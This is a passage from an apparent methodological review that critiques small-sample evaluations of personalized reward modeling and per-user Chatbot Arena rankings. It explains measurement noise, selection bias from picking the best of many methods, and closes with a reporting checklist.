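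Results from two users did not carry over even to four. Meta Reward Modeling was 16 points ahead of putting the context pairs in the prompt on UF-P-2, but one point behind on UF-P-4. With a slightly larger Llama model, it stayed two points ahead on UF-P-4. Results did not carry over between studies either. Poddar and colleagues reported improvements of 10–25% over existing methods across their language datasets, and showed that their method learns user vectors that separate people with opposed preferences. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which used small language models and only four context pairs, the same method performed at chance on UF-P-2.

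The margins of error in Wang and colleagues' paper, about half a point for their own method, measure variation across three training runs with different random seeds. With 832 test examples, the choice of examples alone gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. Their method's lead of almost six points on UF-P-2 is probably too large for that error to explain. This lead supports the claim that the method can learn two or four fixed rating rules and tell from a few choices which one applies.

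Neither set can show that a method adapts to someone new. Training on three of UF-P-4's users and testing on the fourth, holding out each user in turn, would come closer to showing this. Even then, the new user would be a rating rule rather than a person with mixed and changing wishes.

### Chatbot Arena: many people with few votes each

Gârbacea and colleagues, by contrast, had enough users for a meaningful average, but very few votes from each user to rank up to 20 chatbots. They kept the 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes. These users each submitted between 25 and 380 distinct queries, with an average of 59. Each vote compares two chatbots, so 59 votes give each of 20 chatbots about six comparisons. For the least active users, each chatbot gets only two or three.

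The average correlation between one person's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry (95% interval −0.01 to 0.10) and 0.43 with Elo (95% interval 0.39 to 0.48). Gârbacea and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling users, which is the right method for an average over people but doesn't correct for noise in each person's ranking. If every person's ranking is noisy, every correlation is too low, and adding more people narrows the interval around a value that is still too low.

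Noise lowers a correlation by a known factor. If the overall ranking is nearly exact, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the variance of the chatbots' true strengths for that person, divided by the same variance plus the variance of the estimation errors. With N votes spread evenly over 20 closely matched chatbots, the error variance on the Bradley-Terry scale is about 38/N, and one unit on that scale equals 174 Elo points. The table assumes that true strengths have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points (an invented figure) and that everyone has exactly the same taste.

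| Votes from one person | Comparisons per chatbot | Typical error in a rating | Expected correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 214 Elo points | 0.42 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 139 Elo points | 0.58 |
| 380 | 38 | 55 Elo points | 0.88 |

Even if everyone had the same taste, the typical person's ranking would appear to agree only moderately with everyone else's. Under these assumptions, an observed correlation of 0.43 from 59 votes corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.74, so noise accounts for most of the gap between 0.43 and 1.

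The much lower Bradley-Terry figure probably also results from scarce data. If a user saw a chatbot twice and preferred it both times, its Bradley-Terry strength has no finite estimate, because a higher strength always fits the votes better. One or two lucky wins can therefore put a chatbot at the top of a user's ranking. With this study's Elo settings, a vote can move a rating by at most 32 points, so a chatbot with few votes stays near the middle.

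Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, and that Elo's higher correlation "likely reflects smoothing toward the aggregate". But they calculated each person's Elo ratings from that person's votes alone, so smoothing can pull the ratings towards their equal starting values but not towards other users' opinions. The Elo result therefore shows that the votes contain a good deal of shared preference, and a method that detects almost none in the same votes has probably missed it.

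Two checks would separate noise from individual taste. One is to simulate users who all have the same taste. Researchers would keep each person's actual match-ups, draw new votes using the win probabilities from the overall ranking, and run the same analysis. If the simulated users also averaged about 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry, the real data would contain no sign of individual taste. If they averaged much more, the difference would measure how far real people depart from the overall ranking.

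The other check splits each person's votes at random into two halves and ranks the chatbots from each half. One half of a person's votes should predict that person's other half better than it predicts a half from someone else. With perhaps 30 votes in each half, the result for one person would be too noisy to interpret, but the average over 115 people and many random splits could show a difference. That difference would still include the effect of topics, since someone who asks mostly about history may rank chatbots by how well they answer history questions.

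Until someone runs such checks, the study supports the claim that a few dozen votes are too few to rank 20 chatbots reliably for one person, but not its stronger conclusion that the overall ranking misleads most people.

### Picking the best of many methods

Studies with small pools often compare a dozen methods and highlight the winner, whose score is partly luck. In the previous section's invented example, the average advantage over eight users had a standard error of 4.2 points. If 12 methods were all exactly as good as the baseline and their errors were independent, the best would appear to lead by 6.8 points on average, more than the six-point advantage in the worked example. Methods tested on the same people have similar errors, which reduces the effect, but with a correlation of 0.5 the apparent lead would still average 4.8 points.

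Tuning creates the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Gârbacea and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict a person's chatbot ratings from the topics and style of that person's queries. The networks reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry compared with predicting the average rating for everybody. They were trained on 97 people and tested on the other 18, but the researchers had also chosen each network's design to minimize the error on those 18. The networks may have found a real pattern, but part of the improvement comes from choosing designs that happened to suit those 18 people, and measuring how much would require testing on others.

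The best protection is to choose the winning method with one group of users and report its score on another. When there are too few users to split, researchers can resample whole users, rank all the methods again each time, and report how often each method comes first. A method that comes first in 40% of the resamples is a candidate for further testing.

### A reporting checklist

Authors could resolve most of the doubts in these cases with information they already have. A report on a small pool should include:

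1. The population the claim is about: these users, new users of a stated kind, or people in general.
2. How the researchers chose the users, and how many they left out. For simulated users, the number of distinct rules, profiles or source models behind them.
3. The smallest, median and largest number of training, context and test labels per user, and who or what supplied them.
4. The number of held-out users, and whether any of their labels influenced features, settings or the choice of model.
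5. A generic baseline trained on the same labels, and the majority choice if users share a questionnaire.
6. Every user's score for every method, alongside the user-averaged accuracy.
7. An interval based on differences between users, and a plain statement of what each "±" measures, since variation across seeds or splits is something else.
8. How often users repeat their own choices, or a statement that nobody knows.
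9. The judge of any generated text, and whether a related model also wrote the responses or supplied the labels.
10. Every method and setting the researchers tried, and which users' data decided the winner.
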